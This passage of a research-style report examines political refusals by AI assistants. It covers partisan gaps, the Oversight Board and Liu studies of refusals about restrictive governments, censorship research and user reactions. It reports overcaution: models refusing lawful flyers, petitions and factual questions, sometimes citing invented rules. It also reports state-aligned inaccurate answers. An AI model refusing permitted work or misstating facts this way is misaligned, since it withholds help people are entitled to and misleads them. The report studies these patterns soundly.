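GPT-3.5 seemed to infer users' politics from other details about them. Its pattern of refusals for fans of the Dallas Cowboys, who are among the most conservative in the NFL, resembled its pattern for people who said they were conservative. Across all the teams, there was a moderate correlation (0.42) between how conservative a team's fans are and how closely the model's refusals for them resembled its refusals for conservatives.

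The experiment was artificial, as few people introduce themselves to a chatbot with five sentences about their identity. ChatGPT wrote the introductions, only five for each group, and some were close to caricature. The numbers are also long out of date, because they come from GPT-3.5. The question is more relevant now because assistants can remember details about a user from earlier conversations. A company could test for the effect by adding a liberal, a conservative and a blank user profile to each of its existing pairs.

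### What equal refusal rates leave out

Refusals may burden one side more even when a model scores perfectly on a paired test. Both prompts in a pair are for the same kind of text, but one side may want that kind of text more often in real life.

An assistant can treat matching requests from two political sides alike and still refuse one side more often, if the sides ask for different kinds of text. In the 2025 test, Claude Sonnet 4 refused 42 percent of requests for Facebook posts and none of those for arguments. Suppose an assistant has these rates for both sides, and each side makes 1,000 requests, all for posts or arguments. Side A has few paid staff and relies on volunteers who write posts, so 800 of its requests are for posts. Side B has a communications office and asks for only 200 posts. The assistant would refuse 336 of side A's requests and 84 of side B's. A paired test would show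 no gap, because it compares only matching requests.

The same can happen when people ask for summaries. If Copilot's violence filter stopped El Touny's article about Israeli bombing in Gaza, and would also stop an equally violent article defending the war, it would pass a paired test. It would still block more requests from whichever side asks more often for summaries of violent texts. Opponents of the war might want summaries of reports on air strikes while its supporters read drier official statements. But supporters who want summaries of testimony from Hamas's attack of October 7, 2023 would run into the same filter.

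## Do models spread governments' speech restrictions across borders?

Many models are more likely to refuse to criticise a government if it punishes its critics, even when the request comes from a country where the criticism is legal. Foreign laws may be the cause, but a model might also refuse because of the text it learned from, because its developer made it cautious about politics in general, or because a protest flyer could put the user in prison.

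### The Oversight Board's test

In March 2026, the Oversight Board sent seven kinds of request to ten models from Anthropic, DeepSeek, Google, Meta, OpenAI and xAI. Two were for criticism, either a protest flyer or a satirical limerick. Three were for a yes-or-no opinion, such as whether the user should support a leader. The other two were for a justification of violence against the authorities or a limerick depicting it.

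The requests concerned ten places. Cambodia, China, Saudi Arabia, Thailand and Turkey actively enforce laws against some kinds of criticism of the authorities. Chile, Japan, Taiwan, the UK and the US have no such laws or hardly ever enforce them. The requests for each place covered four targets: a high office, a named leader, a governing institution or party, and the government in general. The Board sent every request five times, in English, from an internet address in Australia. Technical failures reduced the planned 14,000 replies to 13,524.

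| Request | Refused, permissive places | Refused, restrictive places |
|---|---|---|
| Critical flyers and limericks | 14% | 34% |
| Opinions | 41% | 41% |
| Violent content | 94% | 92% |

The equal rates for opinions suggest that merely mentioning China or Saudi Arabia doesn't cause more refusals. The violent requests are weaker evidence, because models refused nearly all of them everywhere, so the rates could not differ much.

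The Board estimated that the odds of a model refusing to write critical material were 8.6 times as high for restrictive places, after allowing for differences between models, places and targets. The size of the effect is very uncertain (95 percent confidence interval 2.8 to 27), but even the low end is a substantial difference. The researchers had switched off the optional content filters of the cloud services they used, so the refusals probably came from the models' training. They also counted a flyer that praised its target as a refusal, so the rates include some cases where the model wrote a flyer but not a critical one.

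Models refused to write flyers more often than limericks. Both criticise the target, but a flyer also helps people gather, and some refusals mentioned this. DeepSeek-R1, for example, warned that a flyer about China could "incite discord".

Other refusals cited the law. Gemini 3 Pro wrote that it could not produce content that "critiques the King of Thailand or violates lèse-majesté laws", which ban insulting a monarch. Some refusals cited rules that don't seem to exist. Claude Sonnet 4.5 (which the Board calls Claude Sonnet 4) refused four of five requests for flyers against Turkey's president, Recep Tayyip Erdogan. It wrote in one reply that its rule "applies to any political figure, regardless of country", but it produced all five flyers against Donald Trump and all five against King Charles.

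The Board's figures for individual models are less reliable than its pooled ones. The report's text says Gemini 3 Flash refused none of the requests for critical material, but a table in the same report shows it refusing 25 percent of those about Taiwan. Six of the table's ten rows probably carry the wrong model's name, since reassigning the names makes the numbers fit the text. The pooled rates don't depend on those names, but they hide large differences between models. The text and table both show that Grok 4 Fast refused none of the requests about permissive places, and the text says it refused none about restrictive ones either. Claude Sonnet 4.5 refused 16 percent of requests about permissive places and 59 percent of those about restrictive ones.

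Taiwan doesn't fit the pattern, because it protects free speech but models often refused requests about it. Averaged across the table's ten rows, they refused about 24 percent of the time for Taiwan, compared with 11 percent for the other four permissive places. They also refused more often about Taiwan than about one of the five restrictive countries. Taiwan's own laws can't explain this. It seems more likely that models have learned to treat anything close to Taiwan's dispute with China as sensitive. The gap was largest for the two models from Anthropic, an American company.

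Turkey is an exception in the other direction, because it enforces its laws against insulting the authorities, yet Gemini 3 Pro and Meta's Llama 4 Maverick each wrote all five flyers against Erdogan. Both models refused all five against the King of Cambodia. So enforcing such a law doesn't reliably lead models to refuse, and they can refuse often even where no such law is enforced.

The study used only seven prompts, and the researchers chose the ten places by hand. They tested the underlying models through cloud services, so people who use the companies' apps may get different results. The Board says it can't determine the cause of the pattern.

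A more serious problem is that the prompts didn't tell the models where the user was. The flyer request began "There is a protest in" and then named the country, so it reads as if the user lives there. The Board reasonably worries that models won't help demonstrators in Brisbane protest against events in China, but none of the seven prompts described a protest in Brisbane.

### How Chinese-developed models answer questions about China

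China's refusal quotas apply to services for the public in mainland China, but people elsewhere also use models developed there. In *Political censorship in large language models originating from China*, Pan and Xu (2026) asked four Chinese and five American models 145 questions about Chinese politics. They drew the subjects from events censored on Chinese social media, Human Rights Watch reports, and Wikipedia pages that China had blocked individually. They asked most models each question in 100 separate conversations.

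BaiChuan refused 60 percent of the questions asked in Chinese, DeepSeek 36 percent, Baidu's Ernie Bot 32 percent and ChatGLM 10 percent. The highest rate among the American models was 2.8 percent, and GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o refused none. Most of the questions were factual, so a refusal harmed users more than it would harm people who wanted a flyer written.

Some answers were worse than a refusal. About 22 percent of DeepSeek's replies were completely inaccurate, meaning they lacked the key facts of a correct answer, compared with 6 to 10 percent for the GPT models. BaiChuan and ChatGLM, at about 8 percent, were no worse than the GPT models, so frequent errors weren't a general feature of Chinese-developed models.

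One inaccurate reply questioned whether Wei Jingsheng was a democracy activist, on the grounds that no official information in China said so. Another, about internet censorship, said that the government manages the internet in accordance with the law and did not mention the Great Firewall, which blocks foreign websites. A third described Liu Xiaobo as a Japanese scientist known for his work on nuclear weapons technology. The claim about Liu may be an ordinary mistake by a weak model, but that is not a good explanation for the other two replies, which follow the official line too closely.

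Some of the refusals may also have occurred because the model lacked the information, since Pan and Xu counted short replies as refusals if they contained phrases such as "I do not know". They made two comparisons to check for explanations other than censorship. The first used 30 of the 145 questions, on subjects that the Chinese government lets people discuss. The gap between Chinese and American models was much smaller on these, so the Chinese models weren't simply worse at answering questions.

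But this comparison doesn't rule out gaps in the training text. The other 115 questions include the ones about dissidents and repression, subjects that censors have removed from Chinese websites. A model trained mainly on those websites would have the least information about these people and events, even if its developer had never trained it to refuse.

The second comparison is better evidence. If missing Chinese text were the main cause, asking in English should have removed most of the gap between Chinese and American models. Every model refused less in English, but the difference between languages was much smaller than that gap.

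Pan and Xu also note that ChatGLM, which refused least of the four Chinese models, was the only one released before China's rules on generative AI took effect in August 2023. They give this little weight because ChatGLM has academic origins and might have been less restrictive anyway. They say their study doesn't establish that regulation caused the refusals. Seven of the nine models date from 2023, so the refusal rates are a poor guide to current products.

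Refusals can also affect people who aren't asking about politics. When the researchers asked DeepSeek for travel advice about the Mutianyu section of the Great Wall, it refused. They suggest a nearby rock inscription praising Mao Zedong may have been the reason. A tourist who got this refusal would be unlikely to guess this.

### The same request about another country

The result of comparing Chinese models with American ones can depend on which models the researchers pick. Liu and colleagues sent four models from each country 58 requests for help with authoritarian projects, such as manipulating an election, and 58 comparably harmful nonpolitical requests. The gap between Chinese and American refusal rates was 18 points larger for the political requests. But when they reassigned the labels "Chinese" and "American" in every possible way, 24 percent of the assignments gave a difference at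 least that large. When they left out GPT-4o and Gemini 3.5 Flash, the difference disappeared.

Whether American or Chinese models appear stricter depends on which ones a study compares. GPT-5.5 refused 90 percent of the political requests and DeepSeek refused 79 percent, so a study of only those two would have found the American model stricter. A study of only Gemini 3.5 Flash, which refused 21 percent, and ByteDance's Doubao, which refused 97 percent, would have found the Chinese model stricter.

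For their main experiment, Liu and colleagues avoided the problem by comparing each model with itself. They wrote 216 lawful, non-violent requests from "an ordinary citizen" on subjects such as pensions, election procedures and rules for online speech. Each request had three versions, identical except for the names of the cities and the government. One was set in China, one in a foreign democracy, and one in invented towns such as Riverton and Oakvale, to check whether models react to any place name.

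| Models | Refused, China | Refused, foreign democracy | Refused, invented towns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four Chinese models | 86.1% | 24.0% | 28.5% |
| Four American models | 22.9% | 0.0% | 0.3% |
| Two small open models | 36.8% | 22.2% | 22.2% |

The Chinese models refused requests about China 62 percentage points more often than the same requests about a foreign democracy. General caution can't explain this gap, since a model that avoided all politics would have refused every version equally often. Kimi K2.6, for example, supplied a plan for organising a lawful petition in a Canadian city, but pointed the user to official channels instead when asked about Chinese cities.

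Half of the requests were for help organising other people, for instance in a petition or a strike, and half were for help writing something alone, such as an opinion piece. In each half, some requests supported the government's policy and others opposed it. This part of the design came from research on Chinese social media, which found that censors often tolerate criticism but remove posts that could lead people to act together.

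| Request to the four Chinese models | Refused, writing alone | Refused, organising others |
|---|---|---|
| Supports the government's policy | 23.6% | 53.7% |
| Opposes the government's policy | 41.7% | 65.7% |

Asking for help organising people raised the refusal rate by 27 percentage points on average, and opposing the government raised it by 15. The models also refused more than half of the requests to organise support for the government, which is hard to explain as just protecting it from criticism.

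Part of the effect is unrelated to politics. In a control test, the Chinese models refused requests to organise harmless events, such as a book drive for a library, 8 percentage points more often than matching requests to write about them. The effect also varied widely between models. Organising raised Doubao's refusal rate by 49 points and Qwen3.8 Max's by 42, but barely changed DeepSeek's. With only four Chinese models tested, we can't assume others would behave like the average.

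The models' refusals were also broader than the censorship described in the earlier research, since they covered two-fifths of the requests to write criticism without mobilising others. When Liu and colleagues asked the models only to classify the requests, three of the four correctly labelled 95 percent of the solitary political tasks as not mobilising anyone, so confusion doesn't explain the extra refusals, at least for those three. Developers who fear penalties may have found it safer to block too much.

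Repeating the experiment in Chinese reduced the gap between China and the foreign democracies from 62 points to 18, though the effect of organising was about as large as in English. The models also gave far more answers that were heavily qualified or only partly helpful: 23 percent of the political answers in Chinese, compared with 2 percent in English. Counting these as failures to help widens the gap in Chinese to 32 points, which is still much smaller than in English.

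The American models are the most relevant to whether speech restrictions spread across borders, because China's rules don't govern what American companies offer in other countries. These models refused far less than the Chinese ones, but nearly all their refusals concerned China. The published rates imply that they refused about 44 percent of the requests to organise people in China and almost none of the requests to write something as an individual. The rates also imply that they refused about two-thirds of the requests to organise opposition in China, but only about a quarter of those to organise support for the government.

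### Asking in another language

Restrictions can also vary with the language of the request, which matters to people who live abroad but read in their first language. In the study of omissions and refusals described earlier, Noels and colleagues asked 14 models to "Tell me about" 2,371 political figures in the six official languages of the United Nations, or as many of those as each model supported. They counted Gemini with its default safety filters on as a separate model from Gemini with its adjustable filters off. Of roughly 156,000 replies, 3.3 percent were refusals.

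The two Russian models, GigaChat and YandexGPT, had very high refusal rates in Russian and refused most often when asked about people born in Russia. Both sometimes gave canned replies, which suggests a filter. DeepSeek and Alibaba's Qwen refused questions about Chinese figures more often than questions about others, but their refusal rates were highest in Arabic, which Chinese censorship doesn't obviously explain. Claude and GPT-4o refused more often in Chinese than in other languages.

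A developer's home country doesn't always predict which political figures its model will refuse to discuss. Gemini with its filters on refused most often about figures from the United States and other developed countries, though American law doesn't forbid people to discuss American politicians. Google was probably trying to avoid controversy in its largest markets. Baidu's Wenxiaoyan rarely refused to discuss Chinese figures, but it left out widely reported facts about them more often than most models.

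That last result is weak. Noels and colleagues could judge omissions of crimes for only nine of the 57 figures born in China, because the models didn't agree closely enough on the rest. Wenxiaoyan's answers were also among the shortest, which left less room to mention anything. The refusals need careful interpretation too, because some came from models that didn't know who the person was.

An older case involved Google's Bard, the predecessor of Gemini. *The silence of the LLMs* (Urman and Makhortykh, 2025) compared Bard with ChatGPT and Microsoft's Bing Chat in Russian, Ukrainian and English. Bard consistently refused to answer questions in Russian about Vladimir Putin, even when Google Search offered the information. Its refusals largely matched censorship guidelines that came from the Russian authorities, according to leaked data from the Russian company Yandex.

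This match doesn't show that Google followed those guidelines. Google could have avoided the same subjects because it worried about inaccurate answers on a war and its leaders in a language it had tested less. Either way, a Russian speaker who asked Bard about Putin got no answer. Bard has since been renamed Gemini, and the result is weak evidence about current versions.

The user's location can also affect how a model responds. Lipphardt, Ali and colleagues (2026), in *There is No War in Ba Sing Se*, sent sensitive questions and statements to 15 models, reaching the online ones through connections in 12 countries. Gemini 2.5 Flash moderated the set about German politics more than half the time when the connection was in India, compared with 35 percent of the time in Germany and 29 percent in Brazil. No Indian law obviously explains this. These rates also overstate refusals, because the researchers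 counted replies that disagreed with a hateful statement as moderated.

### Which explanation fits the evidence?

Each of the four main explanations makes a prediction that the others don't clearly share, so researchers can partly tell them apart by changing one factor at a time.

| Possible cause | What researchers could compare | What would support it |
|---|---|---|
| Law | One company's models before and after a law takes effect | More refusals afterwards, only on subjects the law covers |
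| Training text | One model asked the same question in two languages | More refusals in the language with more censored text |
| General caution | One model given the same request about several countries | Similar refusal rates for every country |
| Concern for the user | The same flyer for a user in Bangkok and one in Brisbane | Fewer refusals when the user is safe |

Law is the most convincing explanation for refusals by Chinese-developed models. China's regulators specify what models must not produce, and the models refuse most on those subjects. Liu and colleagues' experiment shows that the setting in China matters, and Pan and Xu's comparison of languages shows that the language of the question accounts for only part of the difference. The evidence lacks a proper comparison of models before and after a change in the law. ChatGLM can't fill this gap because it is a single model and differs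 from the others in too many ways.

Companies may refuse more than their government wants. In May 2024, Valery Fadeyev, the head of Russia's Presidential Human Rights Council, complained that chatbots from Yandex and VKontakte wouldn't answer questions about the status of occupied eastern Ukraine or the massacre in Bucha. The Moscow Times' *Russia's Human Rights Chief Slams Chatbots for Dodging Ukraine War Questions* (2024) reports that he was surprised because ChatGPT did answer. Fadeyev may have wanted the chatbots to give the Russian government's version rather than speak freely. But he saw their silence as a failure, while the companies had apparently decided it was safer than saying something wrong.

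Foreign laws could affect American models less directly, without any official asking for a restriction. Most of the companies in the Oversight Board's study tell their users not to break local laws. If a developer also trains a model not to help with crimes, the model may treat writing a flyer against Thailand's king as helping with a crime, because such a flyer is illegal in Thailand. The Gemini 3 Pro refusals that mentioned lèse-majesté fit this explanation, if the stated reason was the real one, but the results for flyers against Erdogan don't fit it well.

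Training text separately affects how models describe governments. In *State Media Control Influences Large Language Models*, Waight, Yang and colleagues (2026) found that commercial models described China's leaders and institutions more favourably when asked in Chinese than in English. Comparing many countries, they also found that models were more favourable to governments in the languages of countries with less media freedom. They acknowledge that this comparison shows only a correlation, and both results concern the tone of answers rather than refusals.

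Noels and colleagues cite earlier research on avoidance itself, which found that Western models avoided topics that China bans when asked in Simplified Chinese, but not when asked in Traditional Chinese. Simplified Chinese is the script used in mainland China, while people in Taiwan and Hong Kong use Traditional. The language is much the same in both scripts, but text in Simplified Chinese is far more likely to come from websites under Chinese censorship. A company that wanted to obey Beijing would have little reason to censor only one script, so training text is the better explanation for this avoidance.

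It can't easily explain the results in English, though. The models in the Oversight Board's study presumably learned from much of the same English text, but their refusal rates for flyers and limericks differed enormously. Grok 4 Fast refused none of these requests, so later training can evidently prevent whatever refusals the text encourages.

General caution explains why some models refuse a lot everywhere, but it doesn't explain differences between countries. Those require the model to have learned that certain countries are sensitive. Taiwan's high refusal rate and the American models' refusals about China both suggest this. A developer could cause it by accident if its raters prefer careful answers about China.

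Critics of refusals discuss concern for the user less than any other explanation, but there is some evidence for it. When models answered the Oversight Board's researchers that there were no good reasons to protest against a restrictive government, 57 percent of the explanations mentioned risk, compared with 12 percent for permissive governments. American models' refusals about China also partly match the danger to the user, since organising a protest against the Chinese government is more dangerous than organising support for it. But a citizen who publishes an article attacking the government may also get into trouble, and the American models almost never refused to help with such articles.

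Concern for the user's safety is a poor explanation for refusals by Chinese-developed models, because they refused about a quarter of the requests set in foreign democracies, where a lawful petition puts nobody in danger.

None of these studies compared requests for the same protest flyer from a user at risk and a user who was safe. Researchers could easily test this by asking for a flyer against Thailand's king, with the protest in Bangkok in one version and outside the Thai consulate in Brisbane in the other. If models refused only the Bangkok version, the refusals would mostly be protecting people in Thailand, and the restriction wouldn't really have spread to another country. If they refused both, Australians would be losing help with lawful speech because of where its target lives. Lipphardt and colleagues did add locations to prompts for models running on their own server and found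 no significant difference, but their questions weren't about joining or organising protests.

The same study offers evidence on whether a restriction remains when people download a model. DeepSeek's online service moderated 41 percent of questions and statements about religion in China, while a copy on the researchers' own server moderated about 24 percent. The average across all the models was below 21 percent. This suggests that much of the restriction is in the company's service, and that people who run the model elsewhere avoid part of it. The evidence is shaky, however, because the paper's abstract and main text disagree about which version moderates more overall.

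## How could a refusal change what a person learns?

A refusal's effect on a person's knowledge is the difference between what they know afterwards and what they would have known if the assistant had answered. Nobody can observe both for the same person, so researchers can only estimate an average effect across people, ideally from a randomised experiment.

A person's knowledge after a refusal depends largely on what they read instead. Suppose someone asks for a summary of the +972 article about Lavender and later takes a ten-question quiz on the article, where they can answer "don't know". The numbers below are invented, and the score is right answers minus wrong ones.

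| What happens | Right | Wrong | Score | Effect of the refusal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The assistant writes the summary | 6 | 1 | 5 | – |
| It refuses, and the person finds and reads the article | 8 | 0 | 8 | +3 |
| It refuses, and the person gives up | 2 | 0 | 2 | −3 |
| It refuses, and the person reads a partisan account | 5 | 4 | 1 | −4 |

The person who reads the article learns more than a summary would have taught, though it takes an hour instead of a minute. The person who gives up learns nothing new. The person who reads the partisan account learns some facts and some falsehoods. If the quiz counted only right answers, that person would seem better informed than the one who gave up, so a study has to measure false beliefs as well as missing knowledge.

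If 60 of every 100 people find the article, 30 give up and 10 read the partisan account, refusals raise the average score by half a point, even though 40 people end up worse informed. If only 40 find it, 45 give up and 15 read the partisan account, the average falls by three-quarters of a point. So we can't tell from a refusal rate whether people learn less, even on average.

Some evidence links censorship to false information. *Cooperative Dynamics of Censorship, Misinformation, and Influence Operations* (Hakami, Feng and Carbunar, 2025) surveyed 384 people from countries including Iran, Cuba and the United States. Those who reported more serious censorship also reported meeting false information more often, and more than 79 percent of respondents agreed that censorship makes information harder to verify. But these are people's impressions, and governments that censor heavily often spread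 propaganda too, so the survey doesn't show that people turned to worse sources because they had lost better ones.

Most research on how people respond to missing information concerns state censorship, especially in China. The findings apply only partly to AI assistants, because a state can block nearly every easy way to find a text, while a user whose request is refused can usually still find the text by searching for it.

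### Friction

Roberts (2014) argues in *Fear, Friction, and Flooding* that Chinese censorship works mainly by making information slightly harder to get, rather than by frightening people. After Google stopped censoring its search results in 2010, the government slowed Google's services and let through only about a quarter of requests to Gmail and Google Plus. Google's share of the Chinese search market fell from almost a quarter in 2010 to 3 percent in 2013. Slowness wasn't the only cause, since the government also blocked Google's uncensored Hong Kong site, and some observers thought Google was already losing to its Chinese rival Baidu.

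Roberts also asked students in Beijing whether they used virtual private networks (VPNs), software that gets around the Great Firewall. Only 8 percent said they often did. Of the others, five people gave government regulation as their reason for not doing so, while most said that getting around the firewall was "too annoying". VPN use was probably even lower outside universities. According to a summary of Roberts's later book, *Censored*, only 5 percent of urban residents surveyed in 2015 had ever got past the firewall.

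The timing of protests provides better evidence that friction matters. Between 2011 and 2013, 120 Tibetans set themselves on fire, many in protest against Chinese rule. Censors remove fewer posts at weekends, and Roberts found that online discussion of weekend protests lasted longer. The protesters probably didn't choose the day based on when censors were working, so the difference suggests that removing posts shortens discussion, unless people discuss everything for longer at weekends.

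Opening a second assistant is easier than installing a VPN, so the extra effort should stop a smaller share of people after a refusal than after a website is blocked, except among those who have only one assistant or need a translation.

Making information harder to get also matters only to people who want it. In *The Impact of Media Censorship*, Chen and Yang (2018) recruited about 1,800 students at two Beijing universities. They gave 18 months of free access to a tool for bypassing China's firewall to a random two-thirds of the students who didn't already have a way around it. Only 53 percent of the students who received just the tool activated it, while 86 percent of those who also won a free video-streaming account activated that account. Fewer than 5 percent of the tool's active users regularly visited foreign news sites.

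Chen and Yang also encouraged some of the students to read foreign news. For two months they sent these students newsletters about blocked news sites, but the newsletters had little effect on reading. For the next two months they paid $2.50 for correct answers in quizzes based on the Chinese edition of the New York Times. Reading rose sharply, and much of the increase lasted after the payments stopped. Over the next 14 months, encouraged students who had activated the tool spent about 4.4 more minutes a week on the site than students who had received only the tool.

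At the end of the experiment, students were asked seven questions about recent censored news. Those who had received both the tool and the encouragement answered 0.9 more correctly, on average, than the others. They did no better on news that the Chinese media had covered. The overall effects on knowledge, attitudes and behaviour were largest for students with few other sources of uncensored information. The published article, Chen and Yang (2019), reports the same main findings.

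Until they were offered money, students mostly ignored the newsletters that told them where to look. Yet Yang concludes, in a summary by the American Economic Association, that "We need to tell people where to look."

Reading more didn't make every belief more accurate. Students who had received both the tool and the encouragement expected the Shanghai stock index to end 2017 at about 3,046, about 317 points lower than other students did. The index ended the year at 3,307, closer to the other students' guess.

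Someone who asks for a summary of a particular article has already shown an interest in it, so the encouraged students are a better comparison than those given only free access, most of whom ignored the news. The encouraged students did learn more, but from months of reading about events that the domestic media had left out. A refusal withholds one summary of a text that is usually available elsewhere, so we should expect a single refusal to have a much smaller effect, except perhaps on people with few other sources.

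### Lost chance encounters

People also learn things they weren't looking for. On May 19, 2015, China blocked all of Chinese-language Wikipedia because the site had switched to encryption and censors could no longer block single pages. Page views fell from 664,694 between 2 and 3 p.m., before the block, to 421,663 between 4 and 5 p.m. Because a technical change rather than a news event prompted the block, the pages that lost views give a fair picture of what people in mainland China had been reading on an ordinary day.

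Researchers used the drop to separate pages people sought out from pages they came across through Wikipedia's homepage. The page on the US one-dollar coin, for example, had about 10 views an hour on May 18. The homepage featured it on May 19, and it had 150 views in the hour before the block and about 25 soon afterwards. From comparisons like this, they estimated that about 42 percent of the lost views were chance encounters. The pages people came across by chance were disproportionately about politics and history, while people were more likely to seek out entertainment and science.

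The estimate is rough because it counts any rise in a linked page's traffic from one day to the next as an effect of the homepage. Page views also don't show whether anyone learned anything.

A refusal removes far less information than blocking an encyclopedia does. Someone who doesn't get a summary of the Lavender article also misses whatever else the summary would have mentioned, such as an official's name or an earlier investigation. But if they use a search engine instead, they may come across more than the summary contained. An assistant is more likely to reduce chance encounters with information if it avoids a whole subject, as the America.gov chatbot did with "political questions", or if it leaves a war out of an overview of the day's news. Nobody seems to have measured this effect for assistants.

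### Curiosity and backlash

Suppressing a text can also draw attention to it. In summer 2013, Roberts ran an experiment that fairly closely resembles a refusal. She gave 150 students at two Beijing universities five minutes to read whatever interested them from a list of blog posts on four current topics, including protests in Hong Kong and fears of an economic crisis. When some students opened their first post on a randomly chosen topic, they saw the error page that a Chinese website displays in place of a removed post.

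These students were more likely than the others to open another post on the same topic next, and they opened more posts on it overall. Two-thirds of the students who said what they thought the page meant blamed government censorship, and the effect was strongest in that group. The effect was not significant among students who thought there was a technical fault or that the blogger had removed the post.

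Students who saw the error page may have gone back to the topic simply because they still hadn't read the post they wanted, while the others had just read one on that topic and may have wanted to read about something else. If that fully explained the result, students who blamed a technical fault should also have gone back to the topic. They didn't do so to a significant degree, but that group had at most about 50 students, too few to rule out a moderate effect.

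The experiment suggests that an open refusal may make some people keener to read a text if they think somebody is hiding it. El Touny, for example, tried three other assistants and wrote a paper about what happened. But a user who takes the refusal for a glitch has less reason to be curious. The students in the experiment also had other posts on the topic in front of them, while someone whose assistant refuses has to think of another place to look. And the students were reacting to government censorship, which may annoy people more than a company's caution does.

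Nabi (2014), in *Resistance Censorship is Futile*, goes much further and argues that censorship is ineffective and makes blocked material popular. This rise in popularity is often called the Streisand effect, after Barbra Streisand, whose lawsuit over a photograph of her house drew more than a million visitors to the website that showed it. Nabi found, for instance, that Google searches for the film *Fitna* rose in Pakistan when the government blocked YouTube over it in 2008. But the controversy around the film could have caused both the searches and the block.

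Nabi's evidence that the blocks were ineffective is weaker still. He writes that they didn't affect YouTube's popularity ranking in Pakistan, but in his own figures the site fell from fourth in September 2011, a year before an indefinite block began, to between ninth and eleventh in 2013 and 2014.

A block can increase access to information even if it makes nobody angry or curious. On September 29, 2014, during protests in Hong Kong, China suddenly blocked Instagram. In a sample of posts tagged with locations in mainland China, daily users fell from 6,368 to 3,376. The remaining 53 percent had to use VPNs or similar tools, and many seem to have acquired them to keep using Instagram. One VPN app rose in a day from 1,229th to sixth among iPhone downloads in China.

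The same tools opened other blocked sites. Sign-ups to Twitter from mainland China rose by more than 600 percent that day, though many of the new users had little interest in politics. Blocked political pages on Chinese Wikipedia received about 160,000 extra views worldwide, and pages about the 1989 Tiananmen crackdown were among those that gained most. Researchers call this a gateway effect, because the tool people acquired to keep a habit also gave them access to political information.

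According to APARC's *China's Great Firewall Is Built on Friction-based Censorship, Says Margaret Roberts*, Roberts considers crises and sudden, visible censorship the "Achilles heel" of friction-based censorship, because people will then seek out information.

Something similar could happen if a popular assistant suddenly stopped discussing a subject that its users often raised. They might switch to a less restrictive assistant and then ask it about other subjects too. But Instagram had no close substitute in China, and its users didn't want to lose their friends and followers on it. A single refusal gives people much less reason to change their habits.

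### A signal that something is wrong with the text

A refusal might instead persuade people that the text is false, dangerous or disreputable. In Roberts's experiment, students who got an error page when they opened a post about protests became more likely to say that the government censors such information. But they drew a conclusion about the government, not about the quality of the posts, and they became more likely to want less censorship.

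The students in Chen and Yang's study undervalued blocked news sources at first, and those who began reading the New York Times came to trust foreign media more. Chen and Yang think unfamiliarity was an important reason for the low opinion, and speculate that state campaigns against Western media contributed. Both explanations could be true even if the block itself did not make the sources look bad.

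An assistant may be more persuasive than a censor, because people choose to ask it for help and its refusals often cite ethics. Most refusals did so in Li and colleagues' test of harmful requests. A reader who gets such a reply about a newspaper article could reasonably become suspicious of the article, even if a crude filter caused the refusal. A vaguer message, such as "blocked content", could also suggest that the material is unsafe. We can't tell from the censorship studies how many readers would draw these conclusions, and there seems to be no direct evidence for assistants.

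### Self-censorship in later questions

A refusal could also discourage people from asking about the same subject again. Roberts looked for a similar reaction to censorship in 516 Chinese bloggers who each had a post removed. She compared up to five posts each blogger wrote just before the removed one with up to five written just after. Among bloggers whose removed post was mainly political, the share of their writing about politics fell by only about 1 percent. The bloggers as a whole didn't post significantly less often, and a sample of their posts was no less critical of the government.

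The study may have missed the people who reacted most. Roberts left out blogs that had disappeared altogether, because she couldn't tell whether the government or the blogger had removed them. She also couldn't observe people whose fear of censorship had kept them from ever starting a blog.

Refusals may teach people that a subject isn't worth raising, even though most users have no reason to fear arrest for asking about it. Someone whose assistant declines two questions about Gaza may not ask a third, even if the assistant would have answered it. If people stopped asking such questions, the refusal rate would fall while the loss of knowledge grew. A same-day quiz on the refused article would not measure this effect.

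We can't easily predict how common this is from the bloggers, who had put time into their subjects and had readers to keep. Typing a question takes a few seconds, so users might drop a subject more easily than a blogger would, or might just as easily try again. Companies could check their usage records for people who stop asking about a subject after a refusal, but outsiders can't see them.

### Omissions that the reader never notices

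Roberts told the USCC, a commission that advises the US Congress on China, that censorship affects most people in China through "taxes on information", such as deleted posts and blocked websites, rather than through threats. People often don't notice the deletions and blocks. Roberts adds in a dissertation that missing posts can mislead people about what others think. If nobody online mentions a protest, readers may conclude that few people support it.

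More than 99 percent of the students in Chen and Yang's study knew about internet censorship in China, but many still underestimated how much they could learn from foreign news. A reader can know that a source leaves things out without knowing what is missing or whether it is worth finding.

The same problem arises when an assistant's answer reads well but is incomplete, even when users have free access to other sources. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a refusal withholds ten facts, and that 80 percent of users find all ten elsewhere and the rest find none. Users then miss two facts on average. An answer that omits two facts causes the same average loss if nobody looks for them.

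Omissions by an assistant should still matter less than state censorship, because a Chinese reader may find the same gap in every domestic source. If an assistant leaves a well-known massacre out of a country's history, its users may hear about the massacre on television. They are much less likely to come across an obscure court case or a local official's record. Audits like the one by Noels and colleagues can count omissions but don't measure what readers know afterwards.

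How openly an assistant declines may therefore matter as much as how often. If Copilot had summarised the +972 article without its most violent passages and told El Touny so, she could have looked them up. Without that notice, she might have thought she had the whole story.

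## How do people react when an assistant refuses?

People generally dislike refusals, and in one large experiment they liked refusals even less than made-up answers. Researchers have mostly asked people to rate refusals, and have seldom observed whether people then search for the text they requested or give up. None of these researchers seems to have tested refusals of political requests.

### Refusals compared with wrong answers

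In *When AI Says "I Am Unable to Answer"*, Nahar, Lee and colleagues (2026) showed 599 American adults 18 questions each, on subjects such as health, law and physics. An AI system seemed to type a reply to each question, but the researchers had prepared the replies beforehand with GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Some replies were true, some were false answers the models had invented on request, and some were refusals. Participants rated their satisfaction with every reply from 1 to 5, and rated the accuracy of all replies except the refusals.

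The five groups differed in how often the system refused and whether it gave a reason.

| Group | True answers | Invented answers | Refusals | Average satisfaction with refusals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No refusals | 9 | 9 | 0 | – |
| Few refusals, unexplained | 8 | 8 | 2 | 1.23 |
| Few refusals, explained | 8 | 8 | 2 | 1.91 |
| More refusals, unexplained | 7 | 7 | 4 | 1.24 |
| More refusals, explained | 7 | 7 | 4 | 1.41 |

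In every group that got refusals, people were most satisfied with true answers, less satisfied with invented ones, and least satisfied with refusals. The published figures imply average scores of about 3.8, 3.0 and 1.4, so the gap between refusals and invented answers was about twice the gap between invented and true ones.

Nahar and colleagues emphasise that people preferred invented answers to refusals despite rating them less accurate than true ones. But participants rated the invented answers only about 0.8 points lower, at roughly 3.1 out of 5. Many probably didn't realise these answers were false, and might have preferred a refusal if they had known.

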